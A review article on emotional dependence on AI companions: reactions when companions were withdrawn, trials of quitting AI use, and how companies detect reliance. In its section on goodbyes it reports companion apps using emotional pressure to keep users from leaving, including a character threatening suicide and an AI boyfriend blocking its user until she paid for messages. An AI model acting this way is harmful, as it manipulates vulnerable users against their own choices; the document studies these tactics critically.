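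Some users report much larger benefits. De Freitas cites a survey of 1,006 student users of Replika, 30 of whom said, without being asked directly, that the app had stopped them thinking about suicide. A survey cannot establish what would have happened without the app, but dismissing these accounts would be wrong, just as it was wrong to dismiss patients' accounts of antidepressant withdrawal.

Self-reports can also overstate a benefit. In Guingrich and Graziano's trial, people who saw Replika as more humanlike said it had helped their relationships more, but they scored no higher on a separate measure of social health. Similarly, Sahandi and Banks found that established users with the closest bonds to their AI felt much more cared for and connected in that relationship, but closeness was only weakly related to their overall loneliness.

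One trial tested whether AI could encourage contact with other people. Elizabeth Dunn, who co-wrote the year-long study of loneliness, and her colleagues asked participants to think of a difficult conversation they needed to have with someone. Half prepared for it with an AI, and the rest talked to the AI about something unrelated. Those who had prepared were more likely to have the conversation. The AI's encouraging manner did not leave them disappointed with the real conversation, even when it differed from the rehearsal. Dunn thinks the AI helped mainly by letting people work out how to begin.

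## When an AI companion is changed or withdrawn

Participants in Kirk's trial knew when they signed up that they would lose their chatbot after four weeks, but people who use commercial AI companions rarely know when they will lose theirs. Companies can change or withdraw a companion at any time, and since 2023 several have done so after users had grown attached over months or years. These changes show how people react when AI support stops without their consent, although nobody designed them as experiments.

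### Four cases

In early 2023, subscribers to Replika could flirt and exchange sexual messages with their companion. On 3 February, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) recounts that the company then removed erotic role-play for users everywhere, without telling them. Companions that used to return users' advances now replied "let's change the subject". Users did not know why or how long the change would last, and moderators on Reddit posted links to suicide hotlines. On 24 March, the company let people who had joined before February switch back to the old version.

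Soulmate, another companion app, shut down later that year. Users had about a week's notice and no help with the transition, according to *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026). The researcher Jaime Banks collected accounts from 58 users around the time of the shutdown. They often described the loss as a death and tried to recreate their companion on another service. Some held digital funerals.

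GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model for 15 months, was a general assistant, but some users came to treat it as a friend. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o for most users. It brought GPT-4o back within days, after protests under the hashtag #keep4o. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) traces what followed. In September OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT might switch models when a conversation turned emotional, even if the user had chosen GPT-4o. On 29 January 2026 the company announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and it retired the model on 13 February.

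To protect its users, Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would bar anyone under 18 from open-ended chats with its characters. The announcement followed the suicide of a 14-year-old user and came under heavy legal pressure. The ban was to take effect by late November, and until then the company limited under-18s to two hours of these chats a day.

| Change | Notice | Steps | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
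| Replika removes erotic role-play, February 2023 | None | One | Earlier users could restore it after seven weeks |
| Soulmate closes, 2023 | About a week | One | Permanent |
| OpenAI removes GPT-4o, August 2025 | None | One | Restored within days |
| OpenAI retires GPT-4o, February 2026 | 15 days | One | Permanent |
| Character.AI ends open-ended chat for under-18s, late 2025 | Roughly a month | A daily limit, then a ban | Under-18s lost open-ended chat |

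Only Character.AI reduced use before ending it, but its time limit acted as a short taper only for the heaviest users. A teenager who chatted for five hours a day went down to two hours and then to none, while one who chatted for an hour a day noticed no reduction until the ban, and then stopped abruptly. Like patients whose doctors forced them to taper opioids, neither could slow the change if it went badly. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) calls the ban much needed, but reports that several users experienced it as "absolute hell".

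### Seven million Reddit posts

In September 2026 Do and colleagues published the first attempt to measure such reactions across many platforms. They found 30 occasions since 2023 on which a company had disrupted people's relationships with an AI. Safety or legal compliance was at least part of the reason in 15 of them. Companies gave adequate notice in only 10 cases and offered practical help, such as a way to save old conversations, in only 8.

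The researchers found a clear starting date and enough discussion on Reddit for 19 of the 30 events. They collected about 7.1 million posts and comments from 44 forums devoted to the affected products, covering the 90 days before each event and the 14 days after it. They used software to classify whether the language of each post or comment expressed anxiety, stress, depression, loneliness or suicidal thoughts, and a separate word list to measure the emotional tone of grief.

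The researchers used interrupted time series analysis, which predicts from the earlier trend what would have happened without the event. For example, if 5% of a forum's posts expressed anxiety each week and the share jumped to 5.5% on the day a company removed a feature, the estimated effect would be half a percentage point. If the share had already been rising, they would measure the jump from the level the trend predicted for that day. They also checked whether the trend changed over the following two weeks. Because a frightening news story could upset people everywhere, they used forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa to account for changes unrelated to AI companions.

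| Language in posts | Rise in odds when the disruption began | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 10.1% | 0.3% to 21% |
| Suicidal thoughts | 11.5% | −1.2% to 25% |
| Stress | 5.8% | 0.2% to 12% |

A 10% rise in the odds is roughly the increase from 5% to 5.5% in the example, or one more anxious post in every 200. The range for suicidal language includes zero, so there may be no effect. Do and colleagues still report it as a finding because their statistical rule limits how many reported effects are likely to point in the wrong direction and doesn't require each range to exclude zero. A rise in suicidal language is therefore more likely than not, but the study doesn't establish one. Depression and loneliness showed no clear average change.

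These averages combine events with very different effects. Some changes removed a way of relating to the companion, as Replika's did. Others only altered its quality, such as an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter its users. The odds of suicidal language rose by about 46% more in the first group than in the second (plausible range 10% to 91%). Loneliness, stress and depression also rose more in the first group. Oddly, so did the positive tone of grief-related language, perhaps because people were writing fond farewells.

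These are measurements of language, and nobody examined the people who wrote it. Developers trained the classifiers on word patterns in forums such as r/SuicideWatch, where they were about 90% accurate. They may be less accurate in forums where users write that a company has "killed" their companion, because such posts use words about death whether or not the writer is thinking of suicide. This could explain some of the rise in suicidal language, particularly after the events that removed a companion outright.

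Each figure is also a share of posts, and the mix of people posting changes. De Freitas and colleagues counted 3,072 posts in Replika forums in the month or so before erotic role-play disappeared, and 9,721 in the rest of February. If upset users post ten times a day and contented ones stay silent, a larger share of posts will express distress even if few users feel it.

Unless users had lost a companion or a service completely, the researchers included an event only if they found evidence of a negative reaction. This excludes updates that nobody minded, so the study's averages overstate the effect of an ordinary product change. The averages could also understate the harm to individuals, because a forum's average will barely move if a few people are devastated and thousands are mildly annoyed.

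### Notice and practical help

Loneliness did not clearly rise on average, but when the company offered no help with the transition, the odds of lonely language went up by 49% more than after events with some support (plausible range 7% to 108%). The gap then narrowed by about 4% a day, a rate that would close it in ten or eleven days. Support took quite different forms. Inflection, the company behind the assistant Pi, let users export their conversations. The maker of Moxie, a robot for children aged five to ten, released a version of its software that let owners keep the robot's basic functions when the company shut down.

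Poor advance communication had no clear immediate effect on anything the researchers measured. Depressive language rose about 1.4% a day faster over the next two weeks where notice was inadequate, but the uncertainty range for that estimate includes zero.

This probably doesn't mean that warning people is useless, because the study was poorly suited to detecting a benefit. It had only 19 events, and it classed notice as simply adequate or inadequate, so Soulmate's single week counted as adequate. It also used one starting date for each event, so it could not separate people's reaction to a closure from their reaction to the news of it, which may be the stronger of the two. The finding about practical help also depends on a small number of events, and companies that help users to leave may differ in other ways from those that don't.

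*No Time to Say Goodbye* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports a small experiment in which 26 people interacted with an AI companion that then stopped either suddenly or after advance notice. Those given notice felt less loss, and the clearest difference was in sadness. The benefit was larger for people who had become more attached to the companion, at about 1.5 standard deviations compared with 0.8 for the others.

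Random assignment makes this better evidence about cause than any forum study. But each condition had only about 13 people, and perhaps six or seven once the researchers divided them by attachment, so the sizes of these effects are very uncertain. The participants had also only just met the companion they were losing. A warning may work differently for someone who has talked to the same companion every night for two years and then has two weeks to dread the last conversation.

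OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o twice, first without notice and later with 15 days' notice, which allows a rough comparison. Wu collected 61,846 posts with the hashtag #keep4o and found that posting peaked around the second withdrawal. Notice did not prevent protest, but the second withdrawal was final and the movement had had six months to organise. Two weeks' warning also gives people time to campaign, so the number of posts can rise even if the warning makes the loss easier to bear.

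Poonsiriwong and colleagues argue that companies should plan endings as part of the product. They closely read about 800 posts about endings from five Reddit forums. Many users thought of the companion as separate from the company's software, so after an update they believed it was still there, trapped behind new safety rules. People who thought the change was reversible tended to keep trying to undo it by re-entering old conversations or moving the character to another service. One wrote, "I'm addicted and I can't stop this cyclical sequence of pain". People who saw the loss as final were more likely to reflect on it and move on.

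The researchers compare this to what psychologists call ambiguous loss, in which someone is neither clearly present nor clearly gone. The companion still answers, but it seems like a stranger. Other people may also dismiss or mock the grief, which makes it harder to talk about. Their proposals therefore aim for an unmistakable ending:

- The companion looks like a cloud instead of a person, so that users expect it to be temporary.
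- When the user makes progress with other people, such as contacting a friend despite social anxiety, the app suggests finishing.
- The user looks back over what she has learned, and a shared ritual marks the end while stating that the companion was not real.

These are drawings of an app, and no trial has tested them. The researchers' own material includes posts by users who believed that their companion had broken up with them. Many were very distressed, so a companion that suggests parting could cause the kind of hurt it is meant to prevent. A planned ending also assumes that the user would be better off without the companion. That may not be true for someone who is housebound and still benefits from it, just as a patient may not be better off stopping a medicine that still works.

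A simpler measure is to let users keep their conversations and characters. Sixth Tone, a news site that covers China, describes a woman who built a chatbot modelled on her ex-boyfriend, using recordings of his voice. She and the chatbot had exchanged more than 35,000 messages when the service shut it down. The article quotes a call for platforms to let users mourn, save their memories and move their characters elsewhere. Saving a conversation costs a company little. Moving a character is less clearly helpful. It might spare the user the loss, but it might also lead to months of trying to revive a companion that never seems quite right.

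In the same forum posts, the few users who chose to end the relationship generally wrote with more sense of closure and asked for less help. One user credited a companion with giving her the confidence to come out as transgender, then left because she didn't want to waste her life "hiding in a digital space", though leaving still hurt. Choice may well make endings easier, but people who choose to stop are also readier to stop, as were the volunteers in the English opioid trial.

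### Withdrawal, grief or anger

The distress after these events could have several causes, which call for different remedies. If users have adapted to regular comfort and are in something like withdrawal, they need a gradual reduction. If they are grieving for a particular companion, a gradual reduction may only prolong the grief, and a clear farewell might help more. If they are angry at the company, they want a say in the decision. There is also an equivalent of relapse, in which the loneliness that the companion had relieved returns.

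Anger is the easiest reaction to find. In Wu's collection, about 23,000 posts gave an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o. Of these, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, and 29% mentioned users' rights or fair treatment. About a third of the posts that mentioned rights gave no other reason, so people could object strongly without expressing attachment. However, anyone posting under #keep4o had already joined a campaign, and campaigns tend to use the language of rights.

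Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, tried to separate anger from grief in 1,482 English posts from the first withdrawal. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work. Posts that complained of losing a choice were nearly twice as likely as others to demand rights (28% against 15%), but not clearly more likely to use the language of grief. This is weak evidence that anger and grief had different causes. Someone who complains about having no choice is already close to talking about rights, so a link between the two is unsurprising. Grief language could also have been anywhere from slightly less common to more than twice as common in these posts as in others, so its link with losing a choice could be as strong as that of demands for rights.

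A survey of 120 Replika users by De Freitas and colleagues gives better evidence of grief. Participants imagined losing their Replika, a pet, and favourite things such as an app, a car and a brand. They expected to be as disappointed by losing the app as by losing Replika (75 out of 100 for both), but they expected to mourn Replika more than the app or any other object (64, compared with 47 for a favourite brand and 75 for a pet). This difference in mourning, despite equal disappointment, suggests that their feelings about Replika were more than a customer's annoyance. However, the company's chief executive helped to recruit these users through official channels, so they were probably fonder of Replika than most users. People also often misjudge how they will feel after a loss.

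When Replika changed, users expressed both sadness and anger. Negative posts rose from 23 a day to 141, while positive posts rose from 24 to 60. Sadness was the most common emotion, at about 43 posts a day compared with 30 for anger, but the difference could have been due to chance.

How people write about a loss also depends on custom. *The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) examined 150 posts from the first 48 hours after GPT-4o disappeared and found attachment in 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones. English speakers more often joked, insulted the company or criticised its decisions. Japanese users probably weren't twice as attached to the same model, so a count of grieving posts partly measures what people feel comfortable saying in public.

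Replacing GPT-4o with another model suggests a way to tell whether users are experiencing withdrawal or grief. A patient who switches from one benzodiazepine to an equivalent dose of another should have little withdrawal, because the second drug acts on the same receptors. Similarly, an equally comforting model should largely satisfy users who had adapted to being comforted, but not those who missed one particular companion.

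*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) compared GPT-4o with two later OpenAI models in 14 scripted conversations about subjects such as grief, panic and self-harm. Users had complained that the newer models were cold, but the average empathy scores were almost identical (8.7 to 8.8 out of 10). GPT-5-mini was better than GPT-4o at noticing a crisis and somewhat worse at avoiding risky advice. If users really had an equally empathetic replacement and were still distraught, that would favour grief over withdrawal as the explanation for their distress.

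The test is not good enough to settle this, because an AI model did the scoring with a tool from the researchers' own company, and all the scores were close to the top of the scale, where differences are hard to see. The newest model they tested was also a smaller relative of the GPT-5 that had replaced GPT-4o. Users may have noticed a real change in warmth that the scores did not show. If so, they lost some of the comfort as well as the companion, and the comparison with an equivalent dose fails.

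The best hint of something like withdrawal comes from people who leave by choice, because they have no company to blame for the loss. Poonsiriwong and colleagues quote a married man who had role-played as a prince with a loyal female knight. He thought about that world constantly, deleted the app for his family's sake, and then felt empty and broken. Another user made rules against sending "one last message" or looking for a replacement character, and kept to them "even when every part of me wanted to break them". These urges resemble craving more than mourning, though people who end a love affair make similar rules. Two posts can't show how common such urges are.

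So far there is good evidence of anger, fairly good evidence of grief, and only anecdotes that suggest withdrawal. This may partly reflect where researchers have looked. Someone who is restless and sleeps badly for a week after losing a chatbot has less reason to write about it than someone who believes a company has killed her friend. In Do's study, stress faded over about two weeks, although that estimate is uncertain. The timing doesn't show what caused the stress, because withdrawal, anger and the first shock of grief could all fade that quickly. A return of long-standing loneliness should last longer unless people find a replacement, and researchers can't tell from a forum who has found one.

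Better evidence would come from following the same people before and after a loss. The main explanations make different predictions:

| | Withdrawal | Grief | Anger at the company | Return of earlier loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who suffers most | The heaviest users, even if not attached | The most attached, even if light users | People who had no say | People who were loneliest before they used AI |
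| An equally good replacement | Brings quick relief | Brings little relief | Helps little if imposed | Helps as long as they use it |
| Gradual reduction | Helps | Helps only if it allows a farewell | Helps only if users agree to it | Only delays the problem |
| Course if nothing replaces the AI | Fades within weeks | Comes in waves, perhaps for months | Flares up with each announcement | Persists |

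Heavy use and strong attachment usually go together, so researchers would need to recruit people who have only one of them, such as someone who vents to an assistant for hours but doesn't care which one. They should ask participants every day about sadness, anger, loneliness, sleep and the urge to open the app, starting well before the change. A company that plans to retire a model could do this, unlike researchers who study forum posts. OpenAI's 15 days of notice in 2026 would have been enough time to enrol volunteers, collect a week or more of answers, and randomly offer some of them a farewell conversation and others a new model set up with the old one's manner and their shared history. If the new model brought relief within a day or two even to people who said it wasn't the same companion, withdrawal would become a much more plausible explanation for their distress.

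## Trials of stopping AI use and products that discourage leaving

People who lost Soulmate or GPT-4o did not choose to stop, and researchers could not compare them with similar users who kept access. A trial can solve both problems by recruiting volunteers and randomly choosing who stops. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports what seems to be the only such trial so far. American ChatGPT users who gave up AI assistants for two weeks became slightly less lonely, and their mood did not clearly change. But most of them used ChatGPT for work and practical questions, so the trial is much weaker evidence about people who use AI for comfort.

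### Two weeks without AI

The researchers, most of them at Stanford, recruited 625 people who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and had held an account for at least a month. They randomly assigned 306 to stop using AI for 14 days and 319 to stop for one day. Because everyone had to stop for at least a day, both groups knew they were in a study of giving up AI, which makes their answers easier to compare. A browser extension blocked 36 AI websites and checked each person's ChatGPT account for new messages from any device. The researchers could learn about the use of other assistants on phones only if participants reported it.

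Loneliness fell by 0.10 of a standard deviation more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. That would move a typical person from the 50th percentile for loneliness to about the 46th. The two-week group also saw people in person more often (by 0.18) and felt better supported (by 0.10), and the gap in daily social contact widened over the fortnight. The groups did not differ significantly in working time, emotional state or general well-being.

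Afterwards, the two-week group described how their social lives had changed. About 42% of answers reported an improvement, and about the same share reported little or no change. In 8%, people said they had turned to someone for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI. Some had asked relatives for recipes or tried out ideas on colleagues. In these cases, AI had been replacing small practical conversations rather than friendship, which could also happen to people who have never confided in a chatbot.

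The true effect may be smaller than the reported 0.10. Participants knew they had given up AI, and those who expected to be more sociable without it may have made more effort to see people. The researchers had also planned the trial to detect an effect of 0.3. Effects that are much smaller than planned for and only just significant often shrink when a trial is repeated, although the repeated surveys made this trial's estimate somewhat more precise.

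Dropout could also have biased the result, since 14% of the two-week group and 26% of the one-day group did not finish. If the extra people who left the one-day group were becoming less lonely, their absence would make stopping AI look more helpful than it was. But to explain the whole effect, their loneliness would have had to fall by about 0.7 standard deviations more than that of the people who stayed, which is a lot to expect in two weeks. Zhao and colleagues also got similar results when they weighted the data to allow for dropout, so dropout probably explains only part of the effect, if any.

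OpenAI helped pay the participants. The researchers say it had no role in the design or analysis, and a company that sells an AI assistant is unlikely to have wanted the main result.

### After the two weeks

Two weeks after the trial ended, 442 people answered another survey. The two-week group was still less lonely than the one-day group, now by 0.16 of a standard deviation. It also reported using AI less. But among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, the two groups did not differ significantly in messages, sessions or time spent.

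People may have told the researchers what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. If they did so about their AI use, they may have done so about their loneliness too. But the self-reports may still be accurate, because the records cover only ChatGPT and only people willing to share them. Judging from its p-value, the estimate for time spent is also too imprecise to rule out a large fall or a large rise.

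If people did return to their old level of use and stayed less lonely, simply being without AI cannot explain the lasting benefit. They might have kept a habit they formed during the break, such as asking a colleague first.

People with older ChatGPT accounts benefited more from stopping, but daily time spent using it made no difference. With opioids, by contrast, longer use was associated with more danger after stopping. However, the ChatGPT result concerns loneliness rather than withdrawal, and early adopters probably differ from later ones in many ways.

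### Whether the trial could have detected dependence

About 84% of participants said they used ChatGPT most often for productivity. A fifth had never used AI socially, and only about 3% of the conversations the researchers collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. If 5% of the two-week group, or about 15 people, were emotionally dependent on AI and became one standard deviation unhappier without it, the group's average mood would worsen by only 0.05 standard deviations. The researchers measured loneliness to within about 0.09 either way, so if they measured mood about as precisely, they probably would not have detected this change.

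There may have been fewer than 15, because participants had to agree to give up AI for $40 a week. Someone who talks to a companion every night and dreads losing it would probably refuse or ask for far more. A trial of stopping benzodiazepines that enrolled only people who expected to manage without them would have the same weakness.

The trial did not use a withdrawal scale. The closest outcome was a measure of problematic AI use, which did not differ significantly between the groups at follow-up. Participants also reported their emotional state in short daily surveys and in longer surveys after about three, seven, ten and 14 days. The main estimate averages the longer surveys, so it could hide a bad first few days followed by recovery. If the one-day group stopped on the first day, the comparison would also miss any distress on that day, because both groups would have felt it.

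Dropout and lapse rates are poor substitutes for a withdrawal scale. The two-week group was less likely to drop out, probably because its members would receive an $80 bonus for staying off AI, compared with under $6 for the others. Among those who finished, 81% of the two-week group and 92% of the one-day group stayed off AI for their whole period. Some of those who lapsed may have craved a conversation, while others may have needed AI to meet a deadline.

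The trial is still useful evidence about ordinary users of a general assistant. Most people who agreed to stop for two weeks were able to, and on average they did not become noticeably unhappier. Those in the two-week group who shared their records spent about 68 minutes less on ChatGPT in the two weeks after the break than in the two weeks before the trial.

### Comparison with giving up Facebook or Instagram

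The design came from research on social media. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports two much larger trials run before the 2020 American election. The researchers paid some people to leave Facebook or Instagram for six weeks and others to leave for only the first week. Meta, which owns both, switched off the accounts.

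| | AI assistants | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 625 | 19,857 | 15,585 |
| Time off (comparison group) | 14 days (1 day) | 6 weeks (1 week) | 6 weeks (1 week) |
| Payment | $40 a week | $25 a week | $25 a week |
| Dropout | 20% | 10% | 13% |
| Difference in dropout between groups | 12 points | About 2 points | About 2 points |
| Emotional state, in standard deviations | No significant change | 0.060 better | 0.041 better |

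The emotional state score combined happiness, depression and anxiety. Its improvements were equivalent to about four people in 100 saying they were happy "often" instead of "sometimes". The Instagram result was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for testing many outcomes.

The AI trial was too small to detect a change in mood of 0.06, so giving up AI could easily improve mood as much as giving up Facebook does. The trial's effect of 0.10 on loneliness does not show that AI does more harm than Facebook, because loneliness and mood are different outcomes.

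Seven earlier, much smaller trials of leaving social media found an average improvement of 0.11, nearly twice the Facebook figure. The largest improvement, 0.47, came from one of the smallest trials, which had 140 people. A larger trial of stopping AI use might similarly find an improvement of less than 0.10.

Allcott and colleagues also tracked some participants' phones. About three-quarters of the time freed by leaving Facebook went to other apps, as did all of the time freed by leaving Instagram. Earlier trials, which relied on self-reports, had suggested a larger shift to offline activities. Zhao and colleagues also relied on self-reports, so they may have overestimated how much extra time people spent with others. However, people can easily replace scrolling in one app with scrolling in another, whereas someone who needs advice and can't ask ChatGPT has a reason to ask a person.

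The social media trials were even less suited to detecting withdrawal. Participants had been off the platform for six weeks when the final survey asked how they had felt over the past four, so it would have missed any distress in the first two weeks.

### Stopping among people who use AI for company

A search found no other trials of stopping AI use. It seems that no trial has asked users of AI companions to stop, or asked anyone to cut down gradually, so there is no trial evidence on whether companion users would have withdrawal symptoms or whether tapering would help.

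The closest evidence comes from the year-long survey of Character.AI users by Zhang and colleagues. About a quarter of those who replied the second time had stopped using the chatbots. Heavy use affected whether people continued, but using the chatbots mainly for company or telling them personal things had no clear effect. If emotional use made an app much harder to leave, one might expect those users to have stayed more often. But many people stop using an app because they lose interest, and the survey results do not cover how stopping felt.

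Some people clearly struggle to stop using chatbots. In *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026) used language models to sort posts from two Reddit forums, including r/ChatbotAddiction. They placed 153 posts under relapse, recovery and support, where "relapse" means going back to the chatbot. Like the patients' accounts of antidepressant withdrawal, these posts show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

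A trial could use much the same method as Zhao and colleagues. It would recruit people who talk to an AI companion most days, then randomly assign them to continue, stop at once or halve their time each week before stopping. Daily surveys would show whether distress peaked early and faded. The researchers would need to let people resume at any time, since some may rely on a companion to get through a crisis.

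### How companion apps respond to a goodbye

People may also find it hard to leave because of how the product responds when they try. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots, which would give an app a clear signal that they are about to leave. Between 12% and 23% of conversations in three collections included a farewell, and the share could exceed half in the longest conversations.

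The researchers then tested six companion apps. They used GPT-4o to simulate a user who exchanged four messages with a companion and then said goodbye. They repeated this 200 times per app and judged whether each reply to the goodbye used emotional pressure to keep the user from leaving. Such pressure appeared in 59% of replies from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.AI, 13.5% from Chai and none from Flourish, an app designed for well-being. The paper's headline figure of 37% is an average that excludes Flourish, and including it lowers the average to 31%.

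The definition of pressure was broad. About a third of the replies counted as pressure only suggested that the user was leaving too soon, which a friend might also do. Others were harder to excuse, such as a character's description of grabbing the user's arm.

On three of the apps, the researchers talked to popular characters, which users create themselves on at least Character.AI. A clingy reply might therefore come from the character's description rather than from a decision by the company. De Freitas and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how the replies arise. Their audit is good evidence that a new user of these apps in 2025 would often have received such messages within minutes, but it can't show whether companies intended this or what messages someone receives after a year with the same companion.

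To test whether the messages work, the researchers asked 1,161 American adults to chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion replied with either a neutral message or one of five messages taken from the audit. People could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

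| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds stayed | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Says it has one more thing to tell the user | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Complains that it got no answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Says it exists only for the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

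All five replies kept people longer than the neutral one. The paper describes the effect as up to 14 times more engagement. This is correct for messages, but it makes the effect sound larger than it is because hardly anyone wrote anything after a neutral reply. The most effective reply added about three messages and 80 seconds.

Replies that promised one more thing kept people in the conversation by making them curious, and more forceful replies made some people angry enough to answer back. They did not stay because they were enjoying themselves. In a sample of those who kept writing, three-quarters repeated that they were leaving, and many were polite about it, including one who offered to come back after eight in the evening.

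The most effective reply was also the one people minded least. They recognised it as more manipulative than a neutral reply, but it made them no more likely to want to quit. A company that tests replies by how long users stay, and watches for complaints, could end up choosing this reply without anyone deciding to manipulate users.

These experiments show that a single sentence can delay a new user's departure by about a minute. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the effect was the same after five minutes of conversation as after 15, so it does not depend on much of a relationship. However, the participants had no attachment to the chatbot and saw the tactic only once. People who are deeply attached to a companion might find its messages much harder to resist, or they might learn to ignore them after a few nights. No one has tested either possibility or, more importantly, whether such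 messages stop people from giving up an app altogether.

### Sixteen people who dated an AI

Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, looked at longer relationships. They interviewed 16 people, nearly all aged 18 to 25, who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI. Some had used companion apps and others general assistants such as ChatGPT. Thirteen of the 16 also shared parts of their conversations with the AI.

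Several people described being drawn back in. One woman decided to delete her AI companion after an exam because she no longer needed its support, but their farewell conversation made her doubt the decision. A man wanted to leave the app Kindroid but kept returning because its animated characters seemed alive. Another man told ChatGPT that he was tired of studying. It replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved, and he found himself reassuring it.

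In the most alarming case, a woman tried to break up with a possessive character on Character.AI, and it threatened to kill itself if she left. She knew it was not real, but it frightened her, and she is now afraid to try another AI relationship. Another user had created the character, basing it on someone in a book who had a mental illness, so the threat may have been part of the role.

Chen and Hiniker conclude that companies design these products to hold on to users. The interviews are good evidence that users can experience them that way, but weak evidence of what the companies intended. They also can't show how often this happens, because there were only 16 participants, recruited online and in some cases because they had already posted about their relationships. Six of the relationships had ended, five of them within about six months, so some participants were able to leave.

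A plea to stay is equally hard to refuse whether a company wrote it or a model learned it from romantic fiction, so the company's intent may matter less to the user than to a regulator. The company can profit either way. One woman's AI boyfriend would block her when they argued, and she had to win him back. The arguments quickly used up her free messages, and then she had to pay for more.

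## How developers and regulators look for dependence on AI

A doctor who prescribed sleeping pills in 1970 might have seen each patient for a few minutes a month. A chatbot company can store every conversation, with its date and length, so it ought to notice dependence much sooner. Governments have been quicker to name the problem with AI than with benzodiazepines. American regulators took almost sixty years to put dependence in the drugs' boxed warning, but China banned AI services from inducing emotional dependence less than four years after ChatGPT appeared.

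Companies and regulators look almost entirely at people who are still using AI. Ruth's dependence became visible only when she stopped taking her tablets. People who give up a chatbot no longer produce conversations for the company to analyse, and the main laws on AI companions don't require anyone to ask how these former users are.

### OpenAI's weekly count

On 27 October 2025 OpenAI published estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of mental distress, with emotional reliance on the chatbot as one of the categories. OpenAI had worked with 170 mental health experts, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Platformer, a technology newsletter, reports the estimate for emotional reliance as 0.15% of users in any given week, or about 1.2 million of more than 800 million people.

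The estimate covers a single week, so the total for a year can't be calculated from it alone. If the same people show these signs every week, the yearly total is also about 1.2 million. If different people show them each week, it could exceed 60 million. The true number must be somewhere between these extremes.

The estimate also depends on how well OpenAI can recognise emotional reliance. EMARKETER's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says* mentions the company's own caution that such conversations are rare and difficult to detect and measure. When a problem is rare, even a good detector can raise more false alarms than true ones. But a detector that only reads conversations will also miss people who never mention how much they rely on the AI. Two very different situations could therefore produce the same estimate:

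| Invented example, per million weekly users | Many false alarms | Many missed cases |
|---|---|---|
| Dependent users | 500 | 10,000 |
| Dependent users the detector flags | 500 | 1,500 |
| Other users it flags by mistake | 1,000 | 0 |
| Published estimate | 0.15% | 0.15% |

In the first case, one user in 2,000 is dependent, and in the second, one in 100. OpenAI could narrow this range by surveying a random sample of users, including people its detector had not flagged. It has done related work before, in a study described by the MIT Media Lab that compared what ChatGPT users reported in surveys with features of their conversations.

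OpenAI also tests how its models reply. According to Gizmodo, the company says it reduced replies that fall short of its desired behaviour by 65–80% in sensitive conversations. In the same announcement, OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. Such tests are worthwhile because a companion chatbot's reply to a goodbye can keep people talking. But the percentage doesn't show how common the bad replies were to begin with. Nor do good replies show that a user is well, since someone could get the recommended reply every night and still be unable to get through an evening without the chatbot.

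### Looking for overreliance in conversations

Some companies count how many conversations involve emotional support, but this is a poor measure of dependence. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tries to identify reliance that might be harmful. It defines overreliance as reliance that becomes compulsive, crowds out other support or weakens a person's judgment, and lists 14 behaviours that may be signs of it.

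Five people looked for these behaviours in 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Replika and Character.AI. They found at least one in 63.2% of the conversations, but signs of actual harm in only 12 (10.5%). The behaviours are therefore too common to serve as a diagnosis. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a company should respond when several of them recur together, starting with mild measures.

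Freely available AI models detected 12 of the 14 behaviours satisfactorily. This slightly overstates their performance, because a behaviour counted as detected if any one of the tested set-ups could detect it. Still, the result suggests that a company could screen conversations for these signs automatically.

The donated conversations were less suitable for studying how dependence develops. Half of the 63 people whose records had usable dates had histories covering no more than a few hours. The researchers also excluded 41 transcripts that contained only role-play, because a character's words may not express the user's feelings. This was sensible, but it would have left out someone like the married man who role-played as a prince and felt broken after deleting the app.

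### Asking users directly

Questionnaires can reveal feelings that people don't mention to the chatbot. For *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026), Chen, Xue and colleagues first interviewed 52 Chinese adults who were emotionally involved with an AI, 35 of whom regarded it as a romantic partner. The researchers asked how they would feel if their whole chat history disappeared and the AI no longer remembered them. Thirty-three of the 52 described bad reactions to an AI becoming unavailable or losing its memory.

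Chen and colleagues used these interviews to write a questionnaire, which they tested on 673 Chinese users. Its 20 items measure how real the AI's affection seems, anxiety about separation, emotional investment and romantic intimacy. They intend it to be neutral about whether an emotional bond with an AI is good or bad.

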